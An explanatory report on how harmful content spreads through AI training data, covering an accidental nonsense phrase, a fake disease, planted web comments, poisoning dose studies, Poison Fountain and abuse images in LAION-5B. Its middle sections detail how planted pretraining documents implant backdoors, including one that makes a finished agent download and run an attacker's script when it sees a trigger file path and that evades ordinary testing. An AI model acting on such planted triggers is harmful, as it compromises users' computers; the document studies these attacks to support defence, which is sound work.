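# How harmful content spreads through AI training data and models, and why it is hard to contain

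## What contamination means and how it can travel

Developers train a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on trillions of words. They adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well, then train it further to answer questions, write code or operate other software. No developer can read all the training data, and some of it is false, dangerous or illegal.

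Contamination happens when harmful content, or a harmful tendency or ability, gets into training data, a model or a running system that its developers meant to keep free of it. It can be an accident or an attack. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) separates passive contamination from active poisoning, in which an attacker chooses text to induce a later behaviour. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for test questions that slip into training data, which make a model's test scores unreliable but don't make the model behave worse. Model collapse is a general loss of quality caused by repeated training on model output. It differs from contamination because no particular claim or habit has to pass from one model to the next.

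### From a scanned journal to a chatbot

Most of the spread of one harmless phrase, "vegetative electron microscopy", can be traced in public sources. The phrase names a technique that does not exist. In the 1950s the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed articles in two columns, and when two of them were later digitised, the software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, had already guessed at this kind of origin, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, then looked for the phrase in AI models.

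They concluded that the models most likely learned it from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages copied in bulk by a program called a crawler. Companies mostly keep secret how they process these pages, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, published its full process for the Olmo 3 models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion crawled documents. They removed pages on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages in languages other than English. That left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies, near-copies and long repeated passages reduced the number to 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored each page for quality, and the final mix could include the best pages up to seven times.

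None of these steps checks whether a sentence is true. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), a study of planted web comments, adds that such filters judge whole documents. One nonsense phrase inside a respectable microbiology article would probably pass, and a good quality score for the article could put more copies of the phrase in the training data. Removing duplicates helps against copied phrases but does little against a false claim that ten websites each word differently.

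The text that survives goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage. The model starts with random weights. It sees a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Training then adjusts the weights towards the right answer, and the process repeats for up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. Snoswell and colleagues tested what older models had picked up at this stage by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense phrase. The earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not, which narrows down when the phrase got in. The later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it.

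Many developers add a shorter stage on more carefully chosen text, called midtraining. These stages produce a base model, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical use. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns to favour the answers that a judge preferred. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, called rollouts. A program or another model scores them, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The order of these steps varies. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence ran RL first and SFT last on the largest model in its open *K2-Horizon* (2026) family.

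Later training can make a phrase or habit rarer without deleting it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which behaviour planted in a small fraction of the pretraining text survived both SFT and preference tuning. RL depends even more on earlier training, because it "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes" (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). But RL can make a rare habit common if the scoring happens to favour it, and then there may be no bad document to find.

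### How output becomes input again

Much of the text that deployed models produce ends up on the web. By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing "vegetative electron microscopy", and the phrase had become more frequent during the 2020s. This increase fits the suspicion that researchers were writing with chatbots, but it does not prove that any one paper was written that way. Two of the papers date from 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 existed.

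Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled about five million pages and corrected for errors in AI-text detection. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that a model had written or edited, and that this share was growing by about 8 percentage points a year. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most connected, so a developer who favours well-linked sources will collect less of this text, but still a good deal.

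Developers also use models to write training text directly, which is called synthetic data. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. *K2-Horizon* documents about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, and four of its six models were trained on a corpus totalling 22 trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS generated much of the synthetic text. The team left most of it unverified, without comparing the maths solutions with reference answers or running the generated code. The team reasoned that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of useful tokens, so scattered errors are ordinary noise.

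That argument is fair for random mistakes but weaker for anything the teacher does consistently, because the student learns consistent patterns. GPT-OSS ended 73% of the programming tasks it wrote with "Good luck!" The team noticed and removed the sign-off before training, but a habit no one noticed would have stayed in the training data.

Rewriting makes contamination even harder to trace. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9% of the midtraining text. A false claim in a comment could end up in those questions in different words, and a search for the original sentence would miss it.

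Text can also reach a model without being used to train it. A chatbot may search the web while it answers, and an agent, a model that acts through software tools, may read messages from other agents. The invented eye disease bixonimania shows why the difference matters. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made it up and described it in early 2024 in two blog posts and two preprints, papers that have not gone through peer review. By April, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing it as real, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched. A few months leaves little time for a new pretraining run, so live search probably explains some of those answers. The preprint server has since taken the papers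 down, which stops chatbots from looking them up there but doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. Three researchers in India also passed the claim on by citing the preprints in the journal *Cureus*, which later retracted their paper, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* (2026).

### Four things that can spread

Bixonimania is a payload, meaning a specific item such as a false claim, a hidden instruction or a nonsense phrase. Payloads are the easiest thing to trace because their wording or content is recognisable. Investigators can search datasets for them and prompt models to see whether they appear in the output. Odder payloads provide better evidence. A model that describes bixonimania must have been exposed to it somewhere, but a common medical myth could have come from anywhere.

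A trait is a tendency in how a model behaves, such as flattering its users or refusing fewer dangerous requests. A single answer can't establish a tendency, so testing for a trait means collecting many answers and comparing how often the behavior appears with the rate in a similar model. The "Good luck!" habit was a trait that left a visible mark, but others may leave none that a reader would spot. *Subliminal Corruption* (Vir and Bhatnagar, 2025) reports one that passed through plain sequences of numbers.

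A model can also contain hazardous knowledge, which is information that would help someone do serious harm, for instance with a dangerous virus. The evidence for it is how well the model answers a tester's expert questions. The knowledge may have no single source, since a capable model can piece an answer together from legitimate textbooks and papers. A search of the training data therefore cannot show whether the model has this knowledge, even if it turns up a dangerous document.

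Illegal material in a dataset, such as images of child sexual abuse, is a problem before any training takes place. The evidence is in the dataset's files or the links to them. The dataset is still unlawful if a model trained on it never reproduces such an image, and deleting the files does not undo what a model has already learned from them.

A single case can involve more than one of these. A backdoor, for example, is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how attackers can implant one by mixing malicious examples into fine-tuning data. Those examples are payloads, but the behaviour the model learns from them is closer to a trait. It is hard to find because tests that don't include the trigger won't reveal it.

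### What isolating a route would take

To shut one of these routes completely, a developer might filter data, delete a dataset or block a connection. This works only if the developer can recognise what is spreading, knows every path it can take, and can cut those paths without the same behaviour arising from what remains. These three conditions are a practical test to apply to each case and don't come from an established theory.

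A keyword filter could find a phrase as distinctive as "vegetative electron microscopy", but Snoswell and colleagues point out that it would also delete legitimate mentions, including their own article explaining that the phrase is nonsense. If the payload is a trait, there may be no keyword to look for.

Knowing every path is harder than it was when models learned mostly from web pages and human annotations. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) built a system that uses public documentation to identify the models and datasets that went into a release. Across four well-documented releases, it found 1,060 dependencies, in chains up to eight steps long. The developers themselves had not known about some of them. The fine-tuning data of one research model, DR Tulu, depended on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 through an intermediate tool. The system can find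 only documented dependencies, so the true number is probably higher. Outsiders can learn far less about the dependencies of a closed commercial model.

Datasets have the same problem. Li and colleagues traced the origins of 83 popular post-training datasets and built a family tree of 430. One of them, Caco-1.3M, contained about 38% of the questions in the maths test Omni-Math. Its makers had never included that test, but the questions came in through datasets further up the tree. A false claim or a poisoned example could spread the same way.

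The nonsense phrase illustrates the third condition, which is the easiest to forget. The phrase had another origin besides the bad scan. The two papers from 2017 and 2019 appear to have got it from a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. A developer who had found and deleted both scanned articles would still have encountered the phrase. Hazardous knowledge raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the harmless sources that remain may be enough to rebuild what the developer removed. RL also raises it, because it can strengthen an unwanted habit again after someone has cleaned the data.

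### Where the comparison with infection helps

Infection is a useful analogy for this subject up to a point, because it directs attention to sources, carriers and contacts. A dataset can carry harmful content from a web page into models whose developers never saw that page. Tracing a model's ancestry resembles finding out whom a patient has met, and a model with a backdoor is a little like a carrier without symptoms.

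The comparison is misleading mainly because a model has no clear infected or healthy state. A language model assigns some probability to almost any phrase, so what matters is how high that probability is and which prompt precedes the phrase. When Snoswell and colleagues gave one version of GPT-3.5 a suitable opening, the nonsense phrase was 2.2 times more likely than the next candidate, but after most other openings it would never come up. For traits, researchers must choose the boundary. Vir and Bhatnagar counted a model as corrupted once its rate of flattery exceeded the original model's by 5%, and a different cut-off would have changed the result.

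The phrase also differs from a germ in that it seems to have appeared in two places by coincidence. The only reliable way to remove contamination from a model is to train it again from scratch, and even then the developer would need to know what to leave out. Training the larger Olmo 3 model, which is small by commercial standards, took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips and cost roughly $2.75 million.

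## Planted text in web comments that reaches training data

The microscopy phrase reached AI models by accident, but someone could plant text deliberately by posting it in a comment section, where strangers can add to a page they don't own. Graf and colleagues wanted to know how often such a comment would remain after a developer cleaned the data.

The researchers posted nothing on live websites, to avoid harming real users. Instead, they took pages from Common Crawl, replaced the existing comments with their own, and ran the altered pages through the public software used to build Dolma 3, the text collection used to train Olmo 3. They also set up private copies of WordPress, the blogging software that ran 85% of the pages with comments in their data, and confirmed that a posted comment appears in the page code that crawlers save.

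### The HALFLIFE estimate

They named their method HALFLIFE. It splits the route into three steps and multiplies the chances of getting through each one:

chance of inclusion = chance that a page accepts the text × chance that the crawl captures it × chance that the filters keep it

The first factor comes from a scan of 181,857 pages, of which 3.4% had a comment system. The second depends on the program that converts web pages to plain text. It removes menus and other clutter, along with some comments, but it kept 71.9% of the planted ones. The third factor is the product of the pass rates for three of the Olmo 3 filters, applied in sequence. The simple rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained.

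0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The result is about 0.13%, or roughly one crawled page in 750. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the factors multiply to the lower figure.)

Only 5.5% of the pages with planted comments survived the filters, but most were rejected for reasons unrelated to the comment. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages survived. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so the rest of the page largely determined the outcome. One page with a test comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the quality threshold. The team also had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, using the filter results as feedback, but survival did not significantly improve. An attacker therefore gains little from polishing the text, probably because it has so little effect on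 the filter results.

The first factor is probably too high. Graf and colleagues counted every page with a comment system as writable, but in their breakdown by platform, only about 23% of such pages had a form open to people without an account. Counting just those pages would lower the estimate to about 0.03%. Many other sites let anyone register, so the true figure may lie in between. However, some sites also run spam protection that doesn't show in a saved page. The filtering figures come from one public pipeline, and commercial developers may filter more or less strictly.

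Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia, a common target in earlier research on poisoning, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison shows how much of the web outsiders can write on, but it is a weaker guide to what an attacker could achieve, because reaching 0.13% would mean commenting on every page in the crawl that has a comment system. In the collection of 252.6 billion documents that Olmo 3 started from, that is more than 8 billion pages. The comparison also counts documents rather than words, so a page with one planted comment counts as much as a full encyclopedia article.

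### Why advertisements fail and opinions survive

Outsiders can also put text on other people's pages by buying advertisements. Graf and colleagues tested ads that networks place automatically and found that this route hardly works, because Common Crawl saves pages without running the scripts that ad networks use to fill their slots. Of more than a million ad slots in the saved pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

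Some crawlers do run the scripts, so the team reloaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser. Most slots then filled, but 75.9% of them held a frame from another website, which browsers seal off from the surrounding page for security. Text appeared in 5.6% of the slots, and no advertiser had written any of it. It was either Google's automatic topic links or stray program code. The test left out sponsored articles and other advertising that a site's owner approves, which can appear as ordinary text.

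Comments that get through the filters may still be altered, because developers increasingly use a model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini on four kinds of planted text. Random characters meant to teach a model to produce gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, and text meant to teach a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. When the planted text paired harmful answers with a trigger, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%, so the backdoor would usually lack the trigger that activates it. Plain claims that one company's product beats another's survived in 65.3%.

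Rewriting therefore protects fairly well against strange strings but poorly against opinions. It may even make an opinion harder to trace. A later section covers the separate question of whether a claim can pass from a model that learned it into the next model's training data.

### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models were safer because an attacker would need far more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual weights in a model). Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest of these trained on over 20 times as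 much clean text as the smallest. The other half, all at the two smallest sizes, trained on half or double the tokens per parameter. The planted documents taught the models a simple backdoor, which was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The backdoor failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

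Dividing 250 by the HALFLIFE estimate gives the number of pages an attacker would have to try:

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they think automated commenting could achieve. Most of the 190,000 attempts would be wasted on pages with no comment section. An attacker who skipped those pages would need about 6,300 successful comments, because only the second and third factors would still apply (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)). That assumes the crawler returns to each page after the comment appears and before a moderator deletes it.

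But the two studies can't be combined as simply as the division suggests. The documents that Souly and colleagues planted averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words is perhaps 50 tokens. So 250 comments would carry about 3% as much text as 250 of those documents, and neither study tested whether that is enough. Rewriting also destroys nearly all planted gibberish.

Another limit is that Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish before any post-training, and they say they did not assess whether it would survive realistic post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* nevertheless cites their work as showing that such behaviour does survive. In a related test, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes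 the 250-document result as applying to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

### A planted command that survives clean training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* examines whether text planted in pretraining data could make a finished AI agent run an attacker's program on a user's computer. Researchers from UC Berkeley, the University of Illinois, Anthropic and other institutions released the study in October 2026.

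The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used the same 100 billion tokens for each, taken from FineWeb, a public dataset filtered from Common Crawl. Planted documents made up 0.1% of those tokens. These documents linked ordinary-looking file paths containing the word "anthropic" to a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands.

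With the largest model, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of 995 test requests. The team collected 32 answers to each request and counted a success if any of them contained the planted command. The command appeared in 50.9% of single answers. The team defends the 32-answer count because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This reasonably measures whether an attacker would eventually get in, but 92.7% is not the risk in a given session. The relative gap between the two rates is larger for weaker backdoors. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the command appeared in 1.8% of single answers, and the 32-answer count raised this to 10.5%.

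Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, and its first stage, SFT, made it much more effective. The 32-answer rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after SFT, then barely changed. The rate was probably lower at first because the base model hadn't yet learned the conversation format used in the tests, so they often failed to trigger the planted rule. SFT taught the model that format without removing the rule.

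Ordinary testing would not have revealed this. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the finished agents never produced the planted command and performed about as well as agents trained on clean data. Planted documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose produced the 92.7% figure, while example conversations that acted it out produced only 3.2%. This makes filtering harder, because a developer can search for odd-looking transcripts much more easily than for a false statement in a technical note.

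The dose was much larger than 250 documents, however. In the study, 0.01% of the corpus corresponds to 50,000 documents, so 0.1% is about half a million. At the HALFLIFE rate, an attacker relying on comments would have to try nearly 400 million pages to place that many. In smaller additional runs, 250 documents produced no successes at any model size. With 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of requests, again counting a request if any of its 32 answers contained the command. The 250-document result holds for gibberish but can't serve as a general threshold for poisoning, because this more complicated behaviour needed far more documents.

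### Do larger models keep more or less of what was planted?

Results from Graf and colleagues seem to contradict the agent study. They planted a preference for one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They then tested which sentence each model assigned a higher probability in pairs that differed only in which company came out ahead. At a dose of 0.1%, the preference shifted the results by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After SFT on clean data, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of that shift and the largest only 2.6. In the agent study, success after post-training rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%.

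The two studies differ in how they measured success, how much text they planted and what that text was meant to do. The 32-answer count doesn't produce the trend, since the rise is even steeper in single answers, where the rates were 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%. The studies also measured different outputs. Graf and colleagues compared the likelihood of two prepared sentences, while the agent study counted what the models wrote freely. One method could still detect a weak preference that the other misses, and neither team applied both to the same model.

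The amount of planted text also doesn't explain the decline that Graf and colleagues found. They gave larger models proportionally more training text, so at the same 0.1% rate their largest model was trained on 20 times as much planted text as their smallest. If the amount determined how much of the preference remained, the largest model should have kept more of it.

The agent study's claim that attacks succeed more often on larger models is weaker once dose is taken into account. In the main experiment, all three models saw the same amount of planted text. In a few extra runs, the team planted 50,000 documents with the rare-string trigger and scaled the training set to each model. The attack then succeeded 0.6% of the time on the smallest model, 20.8% on the middle one and 0.8% on the largest. These were single runs, and results vary a lot between runs (in the main experiment, the middle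 model ranged from 24% to 84%). Still, the steady rise with size has only really been shown for a fixed share of a fixed corpus, and it may not hold for an attacker with a fixed number of documents.

The best available test of the payload is an older study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. In it, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted the same kind of preferences, and Graf and colleagues later borrowed three of their brand pairs. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, conditions close to those of the agent study. The preferences survived both SFT and preference tuning, but they did not consistently grow stronger in larger models.

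Other payloads in the same experiments behaved differently. A backdoor that made the model repeat its private instructions was more effective in larger models. One meant to make the model give harmful answers did not measurably survive post-training at any model size, so a trigger alone does not ensure that a backdoor will last.

| Study | What the planted text taught | Model sizes (parameters) | Amount planted | Effect of size |
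|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues | Preference between rival companies | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.1% of a corpus that grows with the model | Larger models kept less after SFT |
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Preference between rival products or false facts | 604 million to 7 billion | 0.1% of 100 billion tokens | No clear pattern after post-training |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Harmful command after a file path | 0.6 to 4 billion | 0.1% of 100 billion tokens | Larger models produced it more often after post-training |
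| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 600 million to 13 billion | 250 documents | Similar at every size, before post-training |

The payload therefore looks like the best explanation, though the evidence is indirect. One possible mechanism is overlap with the clean training data. Chat examples train a model to answer all kinds of questions, including ones about products, and safety examples train it to refuse harmful requests. Both could weaken a planted behaviour of the same kind, but nothing in the clean data would contradict the planted rule about file paths. Planting a brand preference and a hidden command in the same set of models would test this directly.

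### Poison Fountain

Some people are already trying to poison training data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, January 2026) describes a project that gives website owners an endless stream of faulty text and code to feed to AI crawlers. Its organisers consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity and write on their website that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". This is good evidence of intent, but it doesn't establish that any model has been damaged.

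In November, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) published the first measurements in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They collected 2,000 samples of the project's output and checked 322 by hand. Of those, about 68% contained an invented fact, a misused programming function or broken logic. They then searched Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026 and found 14 documents of the project's output, all from its own feed. The real number could be higher, because the service writes something new for every request and there is no fixed text to search for. But 14 is far fewer than even the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments.

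In the same study, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the filtering steps behind several public datasets and ran the samples through them. The filters for C4 kept 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text, those for FineWeb kept 13.0%, and those for DCLM kept 0.1%. The DCLM filters also kept only 0.2% of ordinary crawled pages, so their low figure is little evidence that they can detect planted text. Most of the rejected samples failed a rule that most words in a document must contain a letter. Genuine technical documentation failed this rule even more often, which shows that the filters were rejecting text for its format and not for its errors.

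The project's code samples did even better, with 93.6% passing the filters used to prepare training data for StarCoder2, a family of models that write code. The rate for real code from GitHub was 95.0%. Those filters check whether code is well formed, not whether it works. However, StarCoder2's training data comes from code repositories rather than web pages, so the faulty code would first have to get into a repository. The team trained no models on this material, so its effect on a model is unknown.

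They did confirm one case of unwanted text from such a tool reaching a released training dataset. Nepenthes is a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages, mainly to waste their time. Common Crawl saved some of those pages in 2025. The team searched two of that year's crawls in FineWeb, more than 443 million documents in total, and found one Nepenthes page.

### Closing the comment route

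The filters in these studies fail the first condition for containment because they can't detect what is spreading. Filters for dangerous subjects, such as those developers use for biological threats, can at least search by topic, but a claim that Citroen makes better cars than Renault looks like any other opinion on the web.

Graf and colleagues suggest defenses that don't require judging whether a comment is true. A developer could strip comments from pages before extracting the text, or filter them separately from the main article. Comparing two crawls of the same page would reveal text that visitors added in between. Website owners could require an account to post, and because WordPress runs most of the pages with comments, a change to WordPress would reach much of the web. For agents, developers can also check each command before it runs, which works even if nobody knows the trigger.

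Stripping out comments would block this route fairly well, but it would also remove discussions that developers often want, as the Olmo 3 team's use of Reddit shows.

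## Child abuse images in the LAION-5B dataset

Child protection organisations keep digital fingerprints of millions of images classed as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and developers can check a dataset against them before training. The makers of LAION-5B, the largest public image dataset when it was released in 2022, did not do this. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found hundreds of known abuse images through the dataset, along with new ones that outside experts confirmed. The makers took eight months to publish a cleaned version, and by then other people had trained thousands of models derived from the original.

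### A dataset made of links

LAION-5B is a dataset of 5.85 billion image links, each with a caption and a few automatically generated labels. LAION, a German nonprofit, took the links from Common Crawl and discarded those whose captions didn't fit the picture. The dataset doesn't include the pictures themselves, so anyone who wanted to train a model had to download them from the original websites. Stability AI, which helped fund the dataset, used parts of it for early versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion.

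LAION tried to keep illegal material out with an image-recognition model and its own list of keywords. David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies online harm, criticised this filtering in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. He said that some of the keywords made little sense and that a child safety organisation could have helped LAION remove every known abuse image while it was assembling the dataset.

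There were early warnings. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023), in 2021 LAION's lead engineer wrote in a public chat that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, the website that hosted the dataset, and waited seven months for an answer.

### How Thiel found the images

US law bars most institutions from viewing such images, even to check what they are, so Thiel's team never looked at any. It selected the links that seemed most likely to lead to illegal images and submitted them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA fetches each image, computes a perceptual hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. A perceptual hash is a short code based on how an image looks, so a slightly altered copy still produces a similar hash.

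The team sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may legally view them. C3P confirmed the correct matches and discarded the false ones. The team then searched the dataset for images related to the confirmed ones and ran those through PhotoDNA too. In one segment of the dataset, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, 27 matches led to 2,773 related images, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of those, but they included only 43 different images, some of which appeared up to eight times.

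Two other methods could detect some images that PhotoDNA could not. A classifier from Thorn, a child safety nonprofit, estimated how likely unmatched images were to be new abuse material, and C3P checked the highest-scoring ones. The team also compared exact hashes, each of which identifies one particular file, with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). This check worked even for images whose links were dead, because the dataset included their hashes.

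| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual hash | Known images, including slightly altered copies | New images, and images no longer online |
| Exact hash | Known files, even behind dead links | New images, and any copy that isn't identical |
| Search for related images | Images similar to confirmed ones | Images unlike any confirmed one |
| Classifier | Possible new images | Whatever it scores wrongly |

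Thiel found 3,226 suspected images in total, and outside experts confirmed 1,008. He considers this a significant undercount. About 30% of the links his team checked were already dead, so a developer who downloaded the dataset in 2022 probably received images that Thiel could no longer find. He told Hendrix that the true number was at least 30% higher, and that his gut feeling was that it was two to five times higher.

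### LAION's own count

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. It had heard about the findings only from a Bloomberg journalist, the day before they were published, and later complained that Stanford had known for weeks and should have warned it first.

For the clean-up, LAION (2024) obtained 16.2 million hashes from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation permitted to search for abuse images, and more from Thiel. C3P's list produced 1,129 matches, the Foundation's 18 and Thiel's 1,714. The matches total 2,861, but LAION removed 2,236 links, presumably because the lists overlap. The removed links include all 1,008 confirmed ones.

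LAION found 2,236 links that matched abuse images known to its partners. The true number of links to known images could be higher, because LAION matched exact hashes and would have missed resized copies. LAION calls the figure a "strict upper bound" since many of the links are probably dead. It argues that the 1,228 links missing from Thiel's confirmed count are very likely dead, but some may have worked, because Thiel checked only part of the dataset and could not get every suspected image confirmed.

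By both counts, there were at least one or two thousand known images. Neither count measures how many uncatalogued images there were, and hash lists can't determine that. LAION concluded that the filters available at the time were not reliable enough on their own, and it now recommends that anyone building a dataset from the web use hash lists.

### How far the recall reached

If LAION had removed only the few thousand links to suspected abuse images, anyone could have found those links by comparing the old and new lists. So when it published the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, it also removed tens of millions of other links so that nobody could pick out the illegal ones. The new version has about 5.5 billion entries. People with an old copy can delete any links that aren't in the new list.

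LAION could only ask them to do so. In December 2023 it urged users to delete or clean their copies, and eight months later it was still urging laboratories to stop using the old version. The Stanford Internet Observatory pointed out in its summary of the case, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, that open datasets are hard to clean or stop distributing because no central authority holds the data.

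Copies of LAION-5B that include the images are a more serious problem than copies of the list of links. When a website takes down an abuse image, the link stops working, but the file stays on the disk of everyone who has already downloaded it. Thiel wrote that having a copy with the images, even one downloaded in late 2023, "implies the possession of thousands of illegal images".

Other datasets can contain the same links as LAION-5B without being copies of it. *CommonPool*, released a year later, also draws on Common Crawl, and its makers say the two datasets overlap substantially, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). LAION's corrections do not automatically carry over to CommonPool.

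Models are even harder to fix, because deleting an image doesn't reverse the changes it made to a model's weights during training. Researchers have recovered near-copies of some training images from Stable Diffusion, which shows that the weights can hold traces of particular pictures.

Thiel recommended withdrawing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no added safety measures. Runway, the company that had released version 1.5, took it down in the last week of August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. It had stayed available for more than eight months after Thiel's report, and people had continued training it on their own material. Thiel estimated in December 2023 that there were thousands of these derived models, and he knew of no platform that had removed any. Taking down the original does not remove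 those models or the copies on people's own computers.

It is also unclear which other models belong on the list. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* names Google's Imagen among the models trained on parts of LAION-5B. Google told 404 Media that Imagen never used LAION-5B, and that only a first, unreleased research version had trained on LAION-400M, an older and smaller dataset. Newer models are even harder to check. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) quotes the documentation of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which describes the training data only as "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". The authors suspect that scrutiny of LAION made developers more secretive. If so, the next contaminated dataset will be harder to find and recall, since Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because it was public.

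### Whether the illegal images explain what the models can do

Image generators can combine concepts that appear only separately in their training data. A model trained on legal adult images and ordinary photographs of children might therefore be able to produce abuse images even if its training data contained none. Thiel's report states that the presence of abuse images in training data does not necessarily have a drastic effect beyond this ability to combine concepts, but that it "likely does still exert influence".

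The best argument that the abuse images directly affect a model's output is that some of them appeared in the dataset up to eight times, and a model is more likely to reproduce an image that is repeated in its training data. Its output could then resemble a real victim, which would be less likely if the model only combined general concepts.

The confirmed images made up 0.000017% of the dataset. Such a small share doesn't prove that they had no effect, as the experiments with 250 planted documents showed for text. However, those documents all trained the model to give one distinctive response, while the abuse images were a few among many pictures of people. Stability AI told 404 Media that its models were trained on a filtered subset, although Thiel says the first versions were also trained on the explicit part of the data. Measuring the effect directly would require training one model with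 the illegal images and one without, which would be a crime in most places.

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing all images of children from the training data would stop a model from producing a picture of a child in a particular situation. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses.

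The researchers first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in images and captions. The best method detected 94% of the images containing children, which would still leave millions undetected in a dataset of billions. Models trained on the filtered data produced the stand-in with high probability within 12 prompts, although the children in the pictures looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Anyone able to change a model's weights could undo the protection with further training, even when the filter had been perfect. Filtering also made the models worse at harmless tasks, such as drawing playgrounds, and they tended to misrepresent women and mothers.

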